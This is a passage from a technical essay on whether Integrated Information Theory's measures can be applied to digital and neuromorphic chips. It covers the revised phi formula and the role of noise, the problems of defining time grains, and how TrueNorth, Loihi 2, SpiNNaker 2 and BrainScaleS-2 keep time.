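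This computer may not pass Kanai and Ma's test. To deal with an old puzzle about idle machinery, they require that the parts that determine how a system would respond to a change also be active in producing its present state. The 117-unit computer stores its target's behaviour as a table. Without intervention, the four-unit target soon repeats a cycle of states, and the computer reads only the rows for that cycle. The other rows would matter only after an intervention, so they seem to be idle in the sense that Kanai and Ma exclude. A program that calculated each simulated unit's next state from a rule, using the same instructions on every step, would be more likely to pass. IIT's proponents would expect little difference between the two programs, because both would run on the same hardware.

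## Does it matter that digital chips are built to be deterministic?

Engineers design digital chips so that the same stored values always lead to the same next values. Neurons are less reliable, since the same input sometimes makes a neuron fire and sometimes doesn't. Under the 2023 formula for φs, reliability generally raises a system's score. Mayner and colleagues posted a revised formula in October 2025, published in *Entropy* in April 2026, under which a perfectly reliable system can score zero.

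### Why a system needs alternatives

The argument starts with a single unit that copies its own state without error. If the unit is on, it was on before and will be on next. An experimenter could switch it off, and it would then stay off. But left alone, the unit has only one possible next state, so from its own perspective "there is no difference to be made".

The revised φs therefore has two requirements. Let p be the probability of the next state the system specifies, given its present state, and let q be the probability of that same state if the present state were unknown.

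- Intrinsic specification is p × log₂(p/q). The 2023 version already used this quantity.
- Intrinsic differentiation is −log₂ p. It is zero when the next state is certain and grows as that state becomes less likely.

Both quantities also have a version for causes. The smallest of the four is the system's intrinsic information, ii, and the new formula is

φs = min(φc, φe, ii),

where φc and φe are the losses from the weakest cut for causes and for effects, as before. In the earlier example of two switches, the specified next state has a probability of 0.9. Its differentiation is only 0.15, so φs falls from 0.76 to 0.15.

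A single unit has no parts to cut, so its φs equals its ii. The results below are for a unit that keeps its state with probability p.

| p | Specification (the 2023 φs) | Differentiation | Revised φs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (pure noise) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.158 | 0.737 | 0.158 |
| 0.744 | 0.427 | 0.427 | 0.427 |
| 0.9 | 0.763 | 0.152 | 0.152 |
| 0.99 | 0.976 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| 1 (fully deterministic) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

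The unit with the highest intrinsic information fails to keep its state about one time in four. In larger systems, intrinsic information is highest when the next state is even less certain. Mayner and colleagues consider systems that enter one particular state with probability p and are equally likely to enter any of the others. With ten units, intrinsic information reaches its maximum of 2 when p is 0.25. The favoured state is still 341 times as likely as any other, because 1,023 alternatives share the remaining probability.

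Too much noise also breaks systems up. Mayner and colleagues vary how strictly the units in a six-unit system follow their inputs. The system splits into pairs when the units follow their inputs loosely. If they follow them very strictly, all six remain a complex, but differentiation limits its φs. The highest φs occurs between these extremes.

The two requirements may not fit together. Specification depends on what would follow from states the system is not in, since those states determine q, whereas differentiation counts only what could follow from its current state. If the unit's own perspective excludes the experimenter's option of switching it off, it is not obvious why that option should still count towards specification.

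### The level of noise can change the grain

Mayner and colleagues also recalculated the smallest example from *Intrinsic units*, in which two units each turn on reliably only if both were on. The units' error rate, p, is both the chance that a unit turns on when both were off and the chance that it turns off when both were on. If only one unit was on, the other's chance of turning on is p + 0.01.

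The pair passes the test for a macro unit at every p between 0 and 0.5, but the macro unit has a higher φs than the two micro units only when p is between 0.096 and 0.5. Two circuits with the same wiring can therefore have different grains because one makes more errors. Marshall and colleagues used p = 0.05, which is below that range. At that value, a macro unit that is off stays off with probability 0.997, so its differentiation is only about 0.004. Their paper appeared eleven days after the revision but still used the old formula, which gave the macro unit a much higher φs than the micro units.

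The revision affects the time grain too. Under the 2023 formula, accumulated errors meant that a single unit always scored highest over one update. Now they can help. If a unit keeps its state with probability 0.9 at each update, and its macro state is its latest micro state, its φs is 0.15 over one update, 0.29 over two, 0.40 over three and 0.35 over four. Mayner and colleagues do not vary the time step in their examples, but these values follow from their formula. (The three-update unit would still have to pass the test for macro units.)

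### Noise in digital and analog circuits

Digital circuits remove noise in two ways. First, a gate treats a range of voltages as a 1 and outputs a full-strength 1, so a slightly low voltage does not get lower from gate to gate. Second, the clock keeps the registers from storing voltages that have not settled. Analog circuits use the voltage itself as the signal, so when the random motion of electrons shifts it slightly, later stages have no standard value to restore it to. In IIT, however, such a shift provides an alternative only if it sometimes changes the state of a two-state unit.

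If errors are rare and independent, a digital chip's differentiation at the grain of one update is about 1.44 times the expected number of errors per update in the whole system. Suppose a chip has a billion units, each of which makes one error in a trillion updates. The expected number of errors per update is 0.001, so the differentiation is about 0.00144, and φs is at most that. At a billion updates per second, this chip would make a million errors every second and would be useless, so a working chip must have a far lower φs at this grain.

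Unpredictable data from a user would not raise it, because IIT holds everything outside the system in its actual state when calculating effects over one update. A program that generates pseudorandom numbers would not raise it either, because the stored values determine the next number.

In the published version of their paper, Mayner and colleagues add that a macro unit can still have a rich set of alternatives when its micro units are nearly deterministic, because many micro states correspond to one macro state. For example, suppose a register keeps its value almost perfectly and forms a macro unit under the earlier majority rule (on in at least two of the last three updates). The macro unit then stays on with probability 0.75, which gives a φs of 0.415, close to the maximum for a single unit.

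A register that never makes an error could not form this macro unit, because a macro unit's constituents must themselves have φs above zero. No macro unit can meet this requirement in a noiseless circuit, so φs is zero at every grain. One error in a billion updates would remove that obstacle. If the macro unit also meets the other requirements, this tiny change in reliability raises φs from zero to almost its maximum. Such a jump is awkward for the theory, and it makes the distinction between deterministic and nearly deterministic chips important.

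*Life as Plasmas* (2026) gives another reason why noise might matter. IIT's calculations depend on what would happen if the system were in other states, and the paper argues that something physical must probe those possibilities, as random noise does in some materials. This requirement goes beyond IIT, which counts a possible state whether or not the system ever enters it.

### The earlier comparison would need redoing

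The revision affects the simulated system as well as the computer. Findlay and colleagues completed their study before the revision, and their second target follows Rule 110, which is deterministic. If the target and the computer are both free of noise, both have a revised φs of zero, and according to the theory neither has any experience. The contrast between one integrated target and a fragmented computer then disappears. The prize essay by Marshall and colleagues includes differentiation in its definition of φs, but the results it summarises come from the earlier study.

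In *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates* (October 2026), Mayeux studied rings of units in which each unit turns on if an odd number of units among itself and its next two neighbours were on. He gave a computer-checked proof that any such ring of at least eight units is a complex under the 2023 formula, provided the number of units is not a multiple of three. The ring has a φs of at least 4, and every smaller part of it scores below 4. With all units on, a ring of 40 has a Φ of at least 1.8 × 10⁴⁶. But these rings are deterministic, so under the revised formula their φs is zero.

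The obvious remedy is to give the computer and its target the same small error rate and repeat the analysis. This might change more than the scale of the old result, because differentiation adds up across units. If two of Mayeux's eight-unit rings are linked by a single connection in each direction, they are separate complexes under the 2023 formula, like the two linked groups of ten units in the earlier example. But if each unit makes one error in a thousand updates, differentiation limits each ring to a φs of about 0.012, while the sixteen units together reach 0.023. The loss from cutting the link would still be about one bit, far more than 0.023, so it no longer limits the score, and the two rings become a single complex at the grain of one update.

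The case against the computer relied on this kind of bottleneck. Part of that case would still hold under the revision, including the exclusion of the clock, but a narrow connection that carries a signal would do less to separate nearly deterministic parts. A low φs would also not imply a low Φ, because Mayner and colleagues change only φs, not the formulas for distinctions and relations. A noisy version of the computer could have fewer, larger complexes than the original 24, and only a new calculation could show whether any of them resembles the target.

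Noise also complicates functional equivalence. A computer that looks up fixed next states cannot reproduce a target that sometimes makes random errors. It would need a physical source of randomness to match the target's probabilities, and its φs would depend on where that source sat in the circuit.

### Kleiner and Ludwig's theorem

In *The case for neurons*, Kleiner and Ludwig (2024) also start from the fact that engineers suppress deviations in chips, but they rely on a different premise, called dynamical relevance. Consciousness is dynamically relevant if a conscious system develops differently over time from what a scientific theory that omits consciousness would predict. In their analogy, a heavy box in the boot is dynamically relevant to a theory of how a car moves because it changes the car's path, but the colour of the seats is not.

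They argue that if consciousness is dynamically relevant and an AI system is conscious, then its consciousness must make the system deviate from its specified computation. But AI systems run on processors that manufacturers check, first by simulating the design and then by testing the finished chips. These checks exclude or suppress any deviation from the specification. They conclude that if consciousness is dynamically relevant, AI systems on such processors are not conscious.

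Kleiner and Ludwig acknowledge that verification is imperfect, but they expect the remaining errors to be random, whereas the effects of consciousness should be systematic. They say their theorem excludes chips because the design forces them to follow a formal specification that has nothing to do with consciousness, so it does not exclude deterministic systems in general. They therefore view noise differently from the revised IIT, under which genuine randomness can give a chip the alternatives it needs. Kleiner and Ludwig doubt that randomness would help if engineers had also verified the probabilities, since consciousness could then influence individual outcomes but not how often each occurs.

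The most direct objection to the theorem denies the premise on the grounds that physics is causally closed. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) presents this argument as an objection to its own position. The laws of physics can in principle predict a system's next state from its present one, and a brain is a physical system. A sufficiently advanced neuroscience could therefore predict that a person looking at a rose will say she is experiencing redness. If that prediction needs only physics, her consciousness does not make her brain deviate from physical law.

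Kleiner and Ludwig argue that experiments on consciousness would make little sense if people's reports did not depend on their experiences. But a report can depend on experience without any deviation from physics if the experience is itself a physical process. A thermometer's reading depends on temperature in the same way, although temperature is just the motion of molecules. The proof also assumes that all scientific theories without consciousness agree with one another, so a deviation from neuroscience must also be a deviation from fundamental physics. This makes the premise much stronger than the everyday idea that consciousness affects what people do. Kleiner and Ludwig called the reason for accepting the premise "very good, if not compelling" in their 2023 preprint, *If consciousness is dynamically relevant, artificial intelligence isn't conscious*, but they state in the published version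 that the paper does not establish it.

The theorem has little force for IIT. Kleiner and Ludwig think that IIT's metaphysics implies dynamical relevance, but they acknowledge that its mathematics does not, because the formulas take a system's physical behaviour as given and never change it. They also define an AI system's consciousness so that it depends only on the computation, not on the physical processes that carry it out, and IIT's proponents reject that assumption.

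## Is the search over time grains well defined for a real circuit?

Every calculation so far, whether it uses the 2023 formula or the revised one, starts from a transition table for a model circuit. IIT then compares φs across all groupings and time steps. This comparison makes sense only if each grouping and time step has its own transition table, and for many descriptions of real systems it is not obvious what that table would contain.

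### Descriptions with a memory

*Computing Integrated Information* (Krohn and Ostwald, 2016) showed that the older Φ requires only the joint probabilities of a system's states at two adjacent moments. This works for Markovian systems, whose future depends only on their present state. *Practical Measures of Integrated Information for Time-Series Data* (Barrett and Seth, 2011) had already pointed out that such systems are unusual in biology. *The Φ measure of integrated information is not well-defined* (Barrett and Mediano, 2019) made this an objection of principle. Because Φ is the maximum over all grains, it is undefined if the future also depends on the past at even one grain.

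Such memory arises easily. The counter in the earlier two-register circuit cycles through 0, 1, 2 and 3, so its present reading determines the next one. Suppose an investigator records only whether it reads 3 ("on") or anything else ("off"). The record then repeats off, off, off, on. If the counter is off now and was on one update ago, it will be off next, but if it has been off for three updates, it will be on next. "Off" alone does not determine whether the counter will be on or off next, because it covers three different readings. A Markovian system remains Markovian if the investigator records its full state only at every second or tenth update, so recording less often does not by itself create this memory.

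The same thing happens with neurons. In *The integrated information Φ of an integrate and fire network*, Danilczuk, Pokropski and Suffczynski (2026) calculated the older Φ for three simulated neurons. In their model, a neuron's voltage rises with each input, leaks away over time and returns to rest after a spike. They recorded only whether each neuron spiked. With one combination of their settings, a neuron has a threshold of 50 millivolts, gains 37.5 from each input and loses half its voltage per time step. A first input leaves it silent at 37.5 millivolts. If another input follows in the next time step, the voltage reaches about 56 millivolts and the neuron spikes. Both times the neuron had been silent and received one input, but it spiked only the second time.

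The simulation contained no randomness, but the table that Danilczuk and colleagues built by counting transitions had probabilities between 0 and 1. They acknowledge that their two-state description may break the Markovian assumption, and they leave open when it is valid. Barrett and colleagues renewed the general objection in April 2026, concluding that IIT's procedure yields no value for a brain because brain dynamics have memory at the grains modellers normally use.

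### Longer histories and fuller states

Barrett and Mediano themselves considered one fix, which is to replace the present state with the last *k* states, treat all such histories as equally likely, and check whether the result converges as *k* grows. For some systems it never converges, because the distant past continues to affect them.

Kleiner and Tull (2020), in *The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory*, proposed another. They impose a state on some of the units, average over the possible states of the rest, and follow the full trajectory of the system's probabilities over time. They must then choose when to read off the effect. They say that in continuous time one could use the rate of change at the start, a fixed interval, or the limit as time goes to infinity, and they find the limit most reasonable.

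The limit would remove the time grain from the theory, but it would also remove most of the integrated information. In the long run, the state of a noisy system with finitely many states usually doesn't depend on where it started. The two switches from the first example, one of which errs 10% of the time, end up equally likely to be in any of their four states, whatever state they began in. If neither ever erred and only one was on, they would swap states forever and there would be no limit. A fixed interval avoids both problems but leaves open which interval to use, which IIT's search over grains was meant to settle. Kleiner and Tull say they do not consider their definitions satisfactory for IIT in general.

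Barrett and colleagues reject the proposal for a different reason. The proposal still relies on a distribution over the present states of some units, and if the dynamics have memory, the present state alone does not determine how likely each next state is. For example, making "on" and "off" equally likely for the counter does not determine how often "on" comes next.

The physicist Max Tegmark notes in *Improved Measures of Integrated Information* (2016) that any classical system is Markovian, or memoryless, over a short enough time step if its state includes the position and momentum of everything in it. If a system remembers only a finite number of steps, one can also add those past states to the present one. This gives at least one description without memory, but IIT has to evaluate the coarser descriptions as well. The added past states would also make odd units, because no experimenter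 can now change what a neuron did a moment ago. They could count as units only if something physical, such as a voltage, still recorded them.

### Deriving every grain from one table

The 2026 framework in *Intrinsic units* contains a stronger reply. Marshall and colleagues derive the coarse table from a complete micro table, giving equal weight to every micro sequence that matches a macro state, rather than building it by observing the system at the coarse grain. For the counter, "off" would mean the readings 0, 1 and 2, equally weighted, so "on" would follow with probability 1/3 regardless of what had happened before.

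The counter would fail their test for a macro unit, but the smallest example in their paper passes it and also has memory. The macro unit in that example is on when both of its constituents are on, and its table gives it a 0.0028 probability of turning on when it is off. As the unit runs, that probability is about 0.0030 just after it has turned off, when one constituent is usually still on, and about 0.0025 after it has been off for a long time.

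For systems like these, the objection in its original form fails, because a complete micro table gives φs a value at every grain, with or without memory. Barrett and colleagues cite a preprint of the framework but do not discuss its rule of equal weights. They could object that 0.0028 does not describe how the unit behaves at any stage of its history, but in IIT the table records what would follow from an intervention, which need not match what an observer sees. Barrett and Mediano themselves write that equal weights are the only choice that does not depend on what an observer knows.

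The reply does require a finest update. Marshall and colleagues define a micro update as one that cannot be divided further, but do not say how long it lasts. The following example, which is not from the literature, suggests that its length matters a great deal.

Two switches, A and B, influence each other gradually. At each micro update, each switch copies the other's state with a certain probability and otherwise keeps its own. The number of micro updates in a macro step varies, but the step's duration stays the same, and each switch copies the other once per step on average. The table shows, in percentage points, how much A's starting state changes the chance that B is on at the end of the macro step.

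| Micro updates in the time step | Chance of copying at each update | A's actual influence on B | Influence under the 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 50 | 25 |
| 10 | 1/10 | 45 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 1/100 | 43 | 0.4 |

As the updates become finer, the actual influence settles at about 43 points, while the influence that counts towards φs shrinks towards zero. As in the two-register circuit, the noise rule stops A from holding its own state while one calculates B's next state, so A can act on B only during the first micro update. Another mapping would not change this limit.

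If time is continuous, there is no finest update, and by this reasoning the two switches would have no integration at any time grain. IIT's proponents could revise the rule, perhaps by letting a unit hold its own state while others respond to it, or they could argue that an update has a minimum physical duration. Until they do either, the framework cannot convert a number of micro updates into a time grain in seconds.

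### Voltages and fields

IIT measures causal power by treating all of a system's states as equally likely. This would be impossible if a quantity such as voltage had an unbounded range, because equal probabilities for infinitely many intervals of equal width cannot add up to one.

Barrett and Mediano illustrate this with a number that goes up or down by one at each step, with equal probability. A unit counts as on while the number is above a threshold. The unit can turn off only when the number is at the lowest value above the threshold, and then it does so half the time. With ten equally likely values above the threshold, the probability of turning off is 5%; with a thousand, it is 0.05%. If the values have no upper limit, the probability shrinks to zero, even though the number itself would keep crossing the threshold.

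Kleiner and Tull answer that a uniform distribution exists over a bounded range. For an unbounded range, they suggest using a standard measure of size, such as length, over a large enough region. But the result can depend on the region chosen, just as the probability of turning off depends on how many values lie above the threshold.

Chips seem easier, because the power supply keeps their voltages within a roughly known range, but one still has to decide whether voltage or current should be uniformly distributed. In a transistor that operates at very low voltage, the current grows roughly tenfold with each added 0.1 volts. Over a range of 0.3 volts, a uniform distribution over voltage gives currents below about 3% of the maximum a probability of one half, while a uniform distribution over current gives them a probability of only about 3%.

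Under the current version of IIT, a voltage can be a unit only if it has exactly two states. Splitting it at a threshold would give it two states, but would hide the differences that gave the simulated neurons their memory. Alternatively, eight two-state units could represent 256 voltage levels in binary. Suppose noise makes levels 127 and 128 equally likely at the next update. In binary these are 01111111 and 10000000, so the eight units would always change together. This would violate Marshall and colleagues' assumption that, given the previous state, each micro unit varies independently of the others.

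Barrett and colleagues see a deeper conflict with physics, because general relativity, Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism and the standard model of particle physics all describe continuous fields that change in continuous time. Space and time may be discrete at extremely small scales, but IIT does not base its discrete units on that possibility. Marshall and colleagues write that their framework does not need space and time to be fundamental, and that a micro system is its transition table. IIT therefore does not depend on any particular physics, but this also means an investigator cannot use physics to determine which units and updates to look for in a piece of silicon.

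As a remedy, Barrett and colleagues suggest calculating consciousness from the present configuration of a field, probably the electromagnetic field, without reference to past or future states. Nobody would then have to choose a time step. However, nobody has found a suitable formula, and Barrett and Mediano concede that the change would alter the theory's foundations. IIT is centrally concerned with what a system would do from other states, and this would matter only indirectly in the new theory.

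### Clock edges, gate delays and spikes

A clocked chip comes closest to IIT's toy models when one reads it once per cycle, at the clock tick. The registers then hold settled bits, time advances in equal steps, and the present contents determine the next ones, provided one counts all of the chip's storage and inputs. If one records only the processor's registers, their next contents can also depend on earlier ones, because a value sent to main memory a second ago can come back.

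But IIT cannot start from this description, because it also has to consider finer grains. Within a cycle, some gates are partway through changing their outputs, some signals are still travelling along wires, and many voltages lie between those that stand for 0 and 1. A complete state would include all of this. IIT would then have to derive the table for one clock cycle from the finer table, and in the two-register circuit the derived table differed from the one observed at the clock ticks.

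Circuits that send spikes at arbitrary moments have no such convenient description. With a time step of one microsecond, two spikes that are 0.3 microseconds apart can fall into the same step, so the record omits their order. If the order affects a later spike, the record has memory. A shorter step fixes this case, but other spikes may be closer together. If the circuit also stores analog voltages between spikes, a record of spikes alone has the same defect as the one for the simulated neurons. Any calculation of φs would therefore depend on more of the modeller's choices than it would for a clocked circuit, but this does not imply that φs is lower.

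### The size of the search

Even with a complete micro table, nobody could carry out the search. *Intrinsic units* gives 2^(2^(nτ)) − 2 possible mappings for a macro unit made of *n* micro units over τ updates. If a clock cycle lasts 100 gate delays, parts of an ordinary chip have the following numbers of mappings.

| Candidate macro unit | Number of possible mappings |
|---|---|
| 8 memory cells over one update | about 10⁷⁷ |
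| 64 memory cells over one update | a number with about 5.6 × 10¹⁸ digits |
| 1 gate over one clock cycle | a number with about 3.8 × 10²⁹ digits |

Most of these candidates would fail the theory's other tests, but someone would need a way to rule them out without checking each one. Calculating φs for even one candidate also takes a lot of computation, because it requires finding the candidate's weakest cut. There are 115,974 ways to divide ten units into two or more groups, and about 5 × 10¹³ ways to divide twenty, before considering the direction of each cut.

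More realistic models make the tables larger too. Danilczuk and colleagues note that if they had divided each neuron's voltage into 100 levels, their three neurons would have had a million states and the table would have had 10¹² entries. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which describes a neuron's ion channels as well as its voltage, would need at least five variables per neuron.

Barrett and Mediano separate this practical problem from their main objection, since a system can have a maximum that nobody can find. But the maximum might also not exist or not be unique. For example, under the 2023 formula, an error-free memory cell has a φs of 1 over one update. It has the same φs over any larger number of updates if its macro state is its latest micro state. A complex must have a higher φs than every overlapping candidate, so none of these grains qualifies. A tiny error rate would break the tie in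 favour of the shortest step. Barrett and colleagues add that, for continuous quantities, φs might keep rising as one distinguishes more states, in which case there would be no best grain.

### Proxies and approximations

Barrett and colleagues state that nobody has computed IIT's quantities for any real physical system. All the calculations use toy models with a finite number of two-state units, which update in discrete steps, have no memory and are assumed to have no smaller parts. The 117-unit computer of Findlay and colleagues also fits this description, and its logical units are much simpler than transistors. Marshall and colleagues accept that no one will fully know a real system's micro table, and they expect their principles to serve "at most" as a guide to likely complexes and units. They treat the table as fixed only for convenience and expect a real one to change at every update.

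Barrett and colleagues call the measures that researchers have applied to brain data proxies for Φ, not approximations to it. One quantity approximates another only if both are well defined and we can put a limit on the difference between them. Newton's theory approximates a rocket's path under general relativity because physicists can calculate how large the error could be. Gross domestic product is only a proxy for a country's standard of living because no formula connects the two.

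Barrett and Seth introduced two of these proxies in 2011, both of which work with continuous recordings. *Estimating the Integrated Information Measure Phi from High-Density Electroencephalography* lists several more. Other studies keep IIT's own formulas and simplify the system. For instance, *Finding continuity and discontinuity in fish schools via integrated information theory* treats a school of fish as a fully connected network, picks a time step and assumes the movements are Markovian.

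According to Barrett and colleagues, such proxy measures capture at most two of IIT's six axioms, usually integration and the variety of possible states. Changing one setting of a model can raise one proxy and lower another. Barrett and colleagues call a measure an approximation only if its largest possible error is known, which is strict, since scientists often use the word without knowing that error. Their other condition, that the quantity being approximated is well defined, is hard to dispute, because an estimate cannot be close to an undefined quantity.

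An engineer with a chip's complete wiring diagram is better placed than a neuroscientist, because she could choose a small group of gates and calculate its φs exactly within her model. If the model's table were the true micro table, and the group met the theory's other requirements, this value would be a lower bound on the highest φs among the candidates that overlap the group. If she took clock cycles as her shortest updates, the value would not be a lower bound, because accounting for the signals within each cycle could raise or lower it.

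## How do neuromorphic chips keep time?

Writing a transition table for a neuromorphic chip requires knowing when its parts change state. Short descriptions of these chips are unreliable on this point. In 2014, HPCwire's *Brainy IBM Chip Packs One Million Neuron Punch* reported that the cores of IBM's TrueNorth chip operate "without a clock". Yet *Compass* (Preissl, Wong and colleagues, 2012), an IBM paper on the architecture, describes a clock tick that reaches every core 1,000 times a second. Both descriptions have some basis, because the tick starts each new millisecond of neural activity but is far too slow to time the chip's logic gates.

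### Event-driven, clockless and brain-like

These three terms often appear together, but they describe different properties. A chip is event-driven if it computes or communicates only when something happens, such as a spike. It is clockless, or asynchronous, if its parts coordinate by local signals instead of a shared clock. It is brain-like to the extent that its organisation or physics resembles that of neurons and synapses. A clocked processor that sleeps until a message arrives is event-driven, and a pocket calculator built from clockless circuits would be no more brain-like than an ordinary one.

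Many event-driven chips are only partly event-driven. On TrueNorth, spikes trigger communication, but every neuron applies a leak to its stored value at each tick, whether or not a spike has arrived. Intel's Loihi 2 likewise updates all its neurons at every time step. Some programs don't have sparse communication either. In *A Compute and Communication Runtime Model for Loihi 2*, Timcheck, Pierro and Shrestha (2026) ran matrix multiplications in which every neuron sends a message at every step.

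The chips also differ in how closely they resemble the brain. In *IBM's TrueNorth*, a talk about programming the chip at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, Carney (2017) considers its neurons closest to the McCulloch–Pitts model, which only adds up weighted inputs and compares the sum with a threshold. Loihi 2's spikes can carry whole numbers of up to 32 bits, and *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025) uses the chip for language models. SpiNNaker 2, from Dresden and Manchester, consists mainly of small ARM processors, a common commercial type, and its neurons exist only in software. BrainScaleS-2, from Heidelberg, has circuits whose voltages rise and fall as a neuron's does.

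### Spikes as addressed messages

In a brain, a neuron reaches others through its own fibre, which branches to thousands of synapses. A flat chip has no room for that many separate wires, so its neurons share wires. When a neuron fires, the chip sends a short message with that neuron's address, and circuits at the receiving end look up which synapses the neuron connects to. *Communication*, a textbook chapter on event-based chips, introduces this scheme as address-event representation.

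Neurons can share a link because wires are much faster than neurons. A link that needs 10 nanoseconds per message could carry 100,000 spikes in a millisecond, while a neuron rarely fires more than once in that time. The message often doesn't need to include the time of the spike, because its arrival time shows when the neuron fired. If two neurons fire at once, a circuit called an arbiter lets one message through first, and the other arrives slightly late.

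On a clockless link, the receiver can't rely on a clock tick to know that the address on the wires has settled. The two sides use a handshake instead, with one wire for requests and another for acknowledgements:

1. The sender puts the address on the data wires and raises the request signal.
2. The receiver reads the address and raises the acknowledge signal.
3. The sender lowers the request signal.
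4. The receiver lowers the acknowledge signal, and the link is ready for the next message.

TrueNorth's cores communicate through a four-phase handshake of this kind. The handshake fixes the order of events but not how long they take, because a busy receiver can delay its acknowledgement for as long as necessary.

Clockless circuits still depend on gate delays. Davies (2018), in a talk for Intel, describes the first Loihi's circuits as "bundled data", a style in which a request signal travels alongside the data and designers delay it just long enough for the data to settle. They must allow for the slowest chain of gates, as on a clocked chip, but only within one small stage instead of across the whole chip. The chip also contains ordinary clocked processors for input, output and management.

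### Four designs compared

| | TrueNorth | Loihi 2 | SpiNNaker 2 | BrainScaleS-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a global clock? | A slow tick from outside the chip | Not for the neuron cores | A central source, but cores run out of phase with one another | Not for the neurons; the digital parts are clocked |
| Is there a common time step? | Yes, normally 1 ms | Yes, of variable length | Timers start one every 1 ms, but nothing makes the cores finish together | No |
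| Do neurons share circuits? | Yes, 256 per core | Yes, up to 8,192 per core | Yes, about 1,000 per core | No |
| Is a neuron's state digital or analog? | Digital | Digital | Digital | Analog |
| Speed relative to biology | About the same | Up to 5,000 times faster | About the same | About 1,000 times faster |

The three digital chips all use time-multiplexing. A core keeps the states of its neurons in memory, and a shared circuit loads one state, updates it, writes it back and goes on to the next. Each TrueNorth core has a single neuron circuit that updates 256 neurons in turn, and between its turns a neuron is only a set of stored bits. With a tick of one millisecond, each neuron gets about four microseconds on average.

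Each Loihi 2 core has a programmable pipeline that runs a short program for each of its neurons, according to Intel's *Taking Neuromorphic Computing to the Next Level with Loihi 2*. Because the neurons share this pipeline, updating a large number of them can take up most of a time step, even if none of them spike. Timcheck and colleagues measured this by putting up to 4,095 neurons that never spiked on a single core.

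SpiNNaker 2 takes circuit sharing furthest, because its neurons share general-purpose processors. Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues (2026) report in *The SpiNNaker2 chip* that the chip's 152 processors can simulate more than 150,000 neurons with a time step of one millisecond. At 300 million clock cycles per second, a processor with 1,024 neurons has about 293 cycles per step for each neuron, including those spent handling its incoming spikes.

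BrainScaleS-2 can't share its neuron circuits in this way. A neuron's state is a voltage that changes continuously, so its circuit is never free to represent another neuron. Each chip has 512 neuron circuits with 256 synapse circuits apiece, and users can combine several neuron circuits into one larger neuron, as *A Scalable Approach to Modeling on Accelerated Neuromorphic Hardware* (2022) explains. A network that doesn't fit on one chip therefore needs more chips. *The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system* (Ilmberger and Schemmel, 2025) describes a rack unit designed for 24 chips, with about 12,000 neurons in total.

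### What starts and ends a time step

**TrueNorth** keeps time with an external tick. At each tick, a core goes through its 256 input lines, called axons. If a spike is due on an axon, the core adds the connection's weight to the stored value of each neuron connected to that axon. Each neuron then applies its leak and fires if its value is above its threshold. Spikes cross the chip without a clock, but the receiving core holds each one in a buffer until a later tick. Each spike carries a four-bit number that specifies its delivery tick, so a programmer can delay it by up to 15 ticks.

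Because of the buffer, a spike's exact arrival time within its millisecond doesn't matter, as long as it arrives before its delivery tick. IBM could therefore build a software simulator with one-to-one equivalence to the chip. Even the chip's random choices can be reproduced, because they come from pseudorandom number generators, which produce the same sequence from the same seed.

The tick can be shorter than a millisecond. Carney doubled its rate to 2,000 per second without trouble, but at 10,000 per second spikes could not enter the chip fast enough, even though her program used less than 0.1% of the chip.

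**Loihi 2** has no such tick, but its neurons still advance in common steps. Davies (2019) lists the stages of a step on the first Loihi. The cores update their neurons, neurons above threshold send spikes, and the spikes travel to their destination cores. All the cores then exchange barrier messages, and the next step begins only when this exchange is complete. *Neuromorphic Core And Chip Traffic Control*, a patent application (Davies, Lines and Tse, 2018), covers this kind of message traffic within and between chips. Intel has built systems with up to 1,152 Loihi 2 chips.

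As *Neuromorphic Nearest-Neighbor Search Using Intel's Pohoiki Springs* (2020) points out, barriers allow each step to take a different amount of real time. Timcheck and colleagues estimate the minimum duration of a step as the longest of five times:

- the neuron updates on the busiest core;
- the multiplications of incoming spikes by synaptic weights on the busiest core;
- the reading of those weights from memory;
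- the traffic on the busiest link between cores;
- the barrier exchange itself.

The estimate uses the longest time instead of the sum because the cores compute while messages are travelling. Across the test programs, the correlation between estimated and measured durations was at least 0.97. So the slowest part of the chip sets the pace, as it does on a clocked chip. But designers of a clocked chip fix the interval in advance for the worst case, whereas on Loihi 2 a step with little work ends sooner.

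Intel's claim that Loihi 2 runs up to 5,000 times faster than biology corresponds to steps of 200 nanoseconds that each represent one millisecond. Intel says the chip's shortest steps take less than 200 nanoseconds. A core with thousands of neurons to update would take longer per step, which would reduce the speedup.

In **SpiNNaker 2**, each processor has its own timers, which wake the processors together every millisecond. A processor first handles the spikes that arrived during the previous step and then updates its neurons one after another. Mayr (2019), in *SpiNNaker 2*, describes the design's assumption as "time models itself", meaning that processors exchange activity every millisecond and each exchange counts as a millisecond of biological time.

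The chip has several clocks. Its processors run at 150 or 300 megahertz, the network between them at 300, and the router that distributes spikes at 400. The processors' clocks come from a central source, but a processor can change its own speed, and buffers connect parts whose clocks are not aligned. Each processor is therefore an ordinary clocked circuit, but the chip as a whole is not. Engineers call this design "globally asynchronous, locally synchronous".

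No barrier delays the next step when a processor is late. Scholze and colleagues ran a network of 7,859 neurons that recognises hand gestures. At 150 megahertz, many processors needed almost two milliseconds for each step, so the researchers lengthened the step to three milliseconds. At 300 megahertz, one millisecond was enough. A processor with too much work for the chosen step can get out of phase with the others, so even a digital chip running a fixed program may not give exactly the same result twice.

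**BrainScaleS-2** has a barrier too, but only at the start of an experiment. When all the chips are ready, an external signal starts them within eight nanoseconds of one another. After that, the neurons run freely, and their voltages keep changing while a message is in transit.

### One spike through Loihi 2

Suppose neuron A fires in time step T and excites neuron B on another core. The physical events can occur at any moment in continuous real time, but the network's own time consists of whole steps.

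| Stage | What happens | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Update | The pipeline in A's core reads A's state from memory, updates it and finds it above threshold. | Network time is T. The real moment depends on what else the core has to do. |
| 2. Message | The core sends a message to B's core, with a whole number attached if the program uses one. | Continuous real time; still step T. |
| 3. Routing | Routers pass the message along, first horizontally and then vertically. | Continuous real time, and longer if the links are congested; still step T. |
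| 4. Synapse | B's core looks up the weight of the connection, multiplies the message's value by it and adds the result to B's input. | Continuous real time; still step T. |
| 5. Barrier | The cores exchange barrier messages. | Network time jumps from T to T+1. |
| 6. Response | B's core updates B, which may now fire. | Network time is T+1. |

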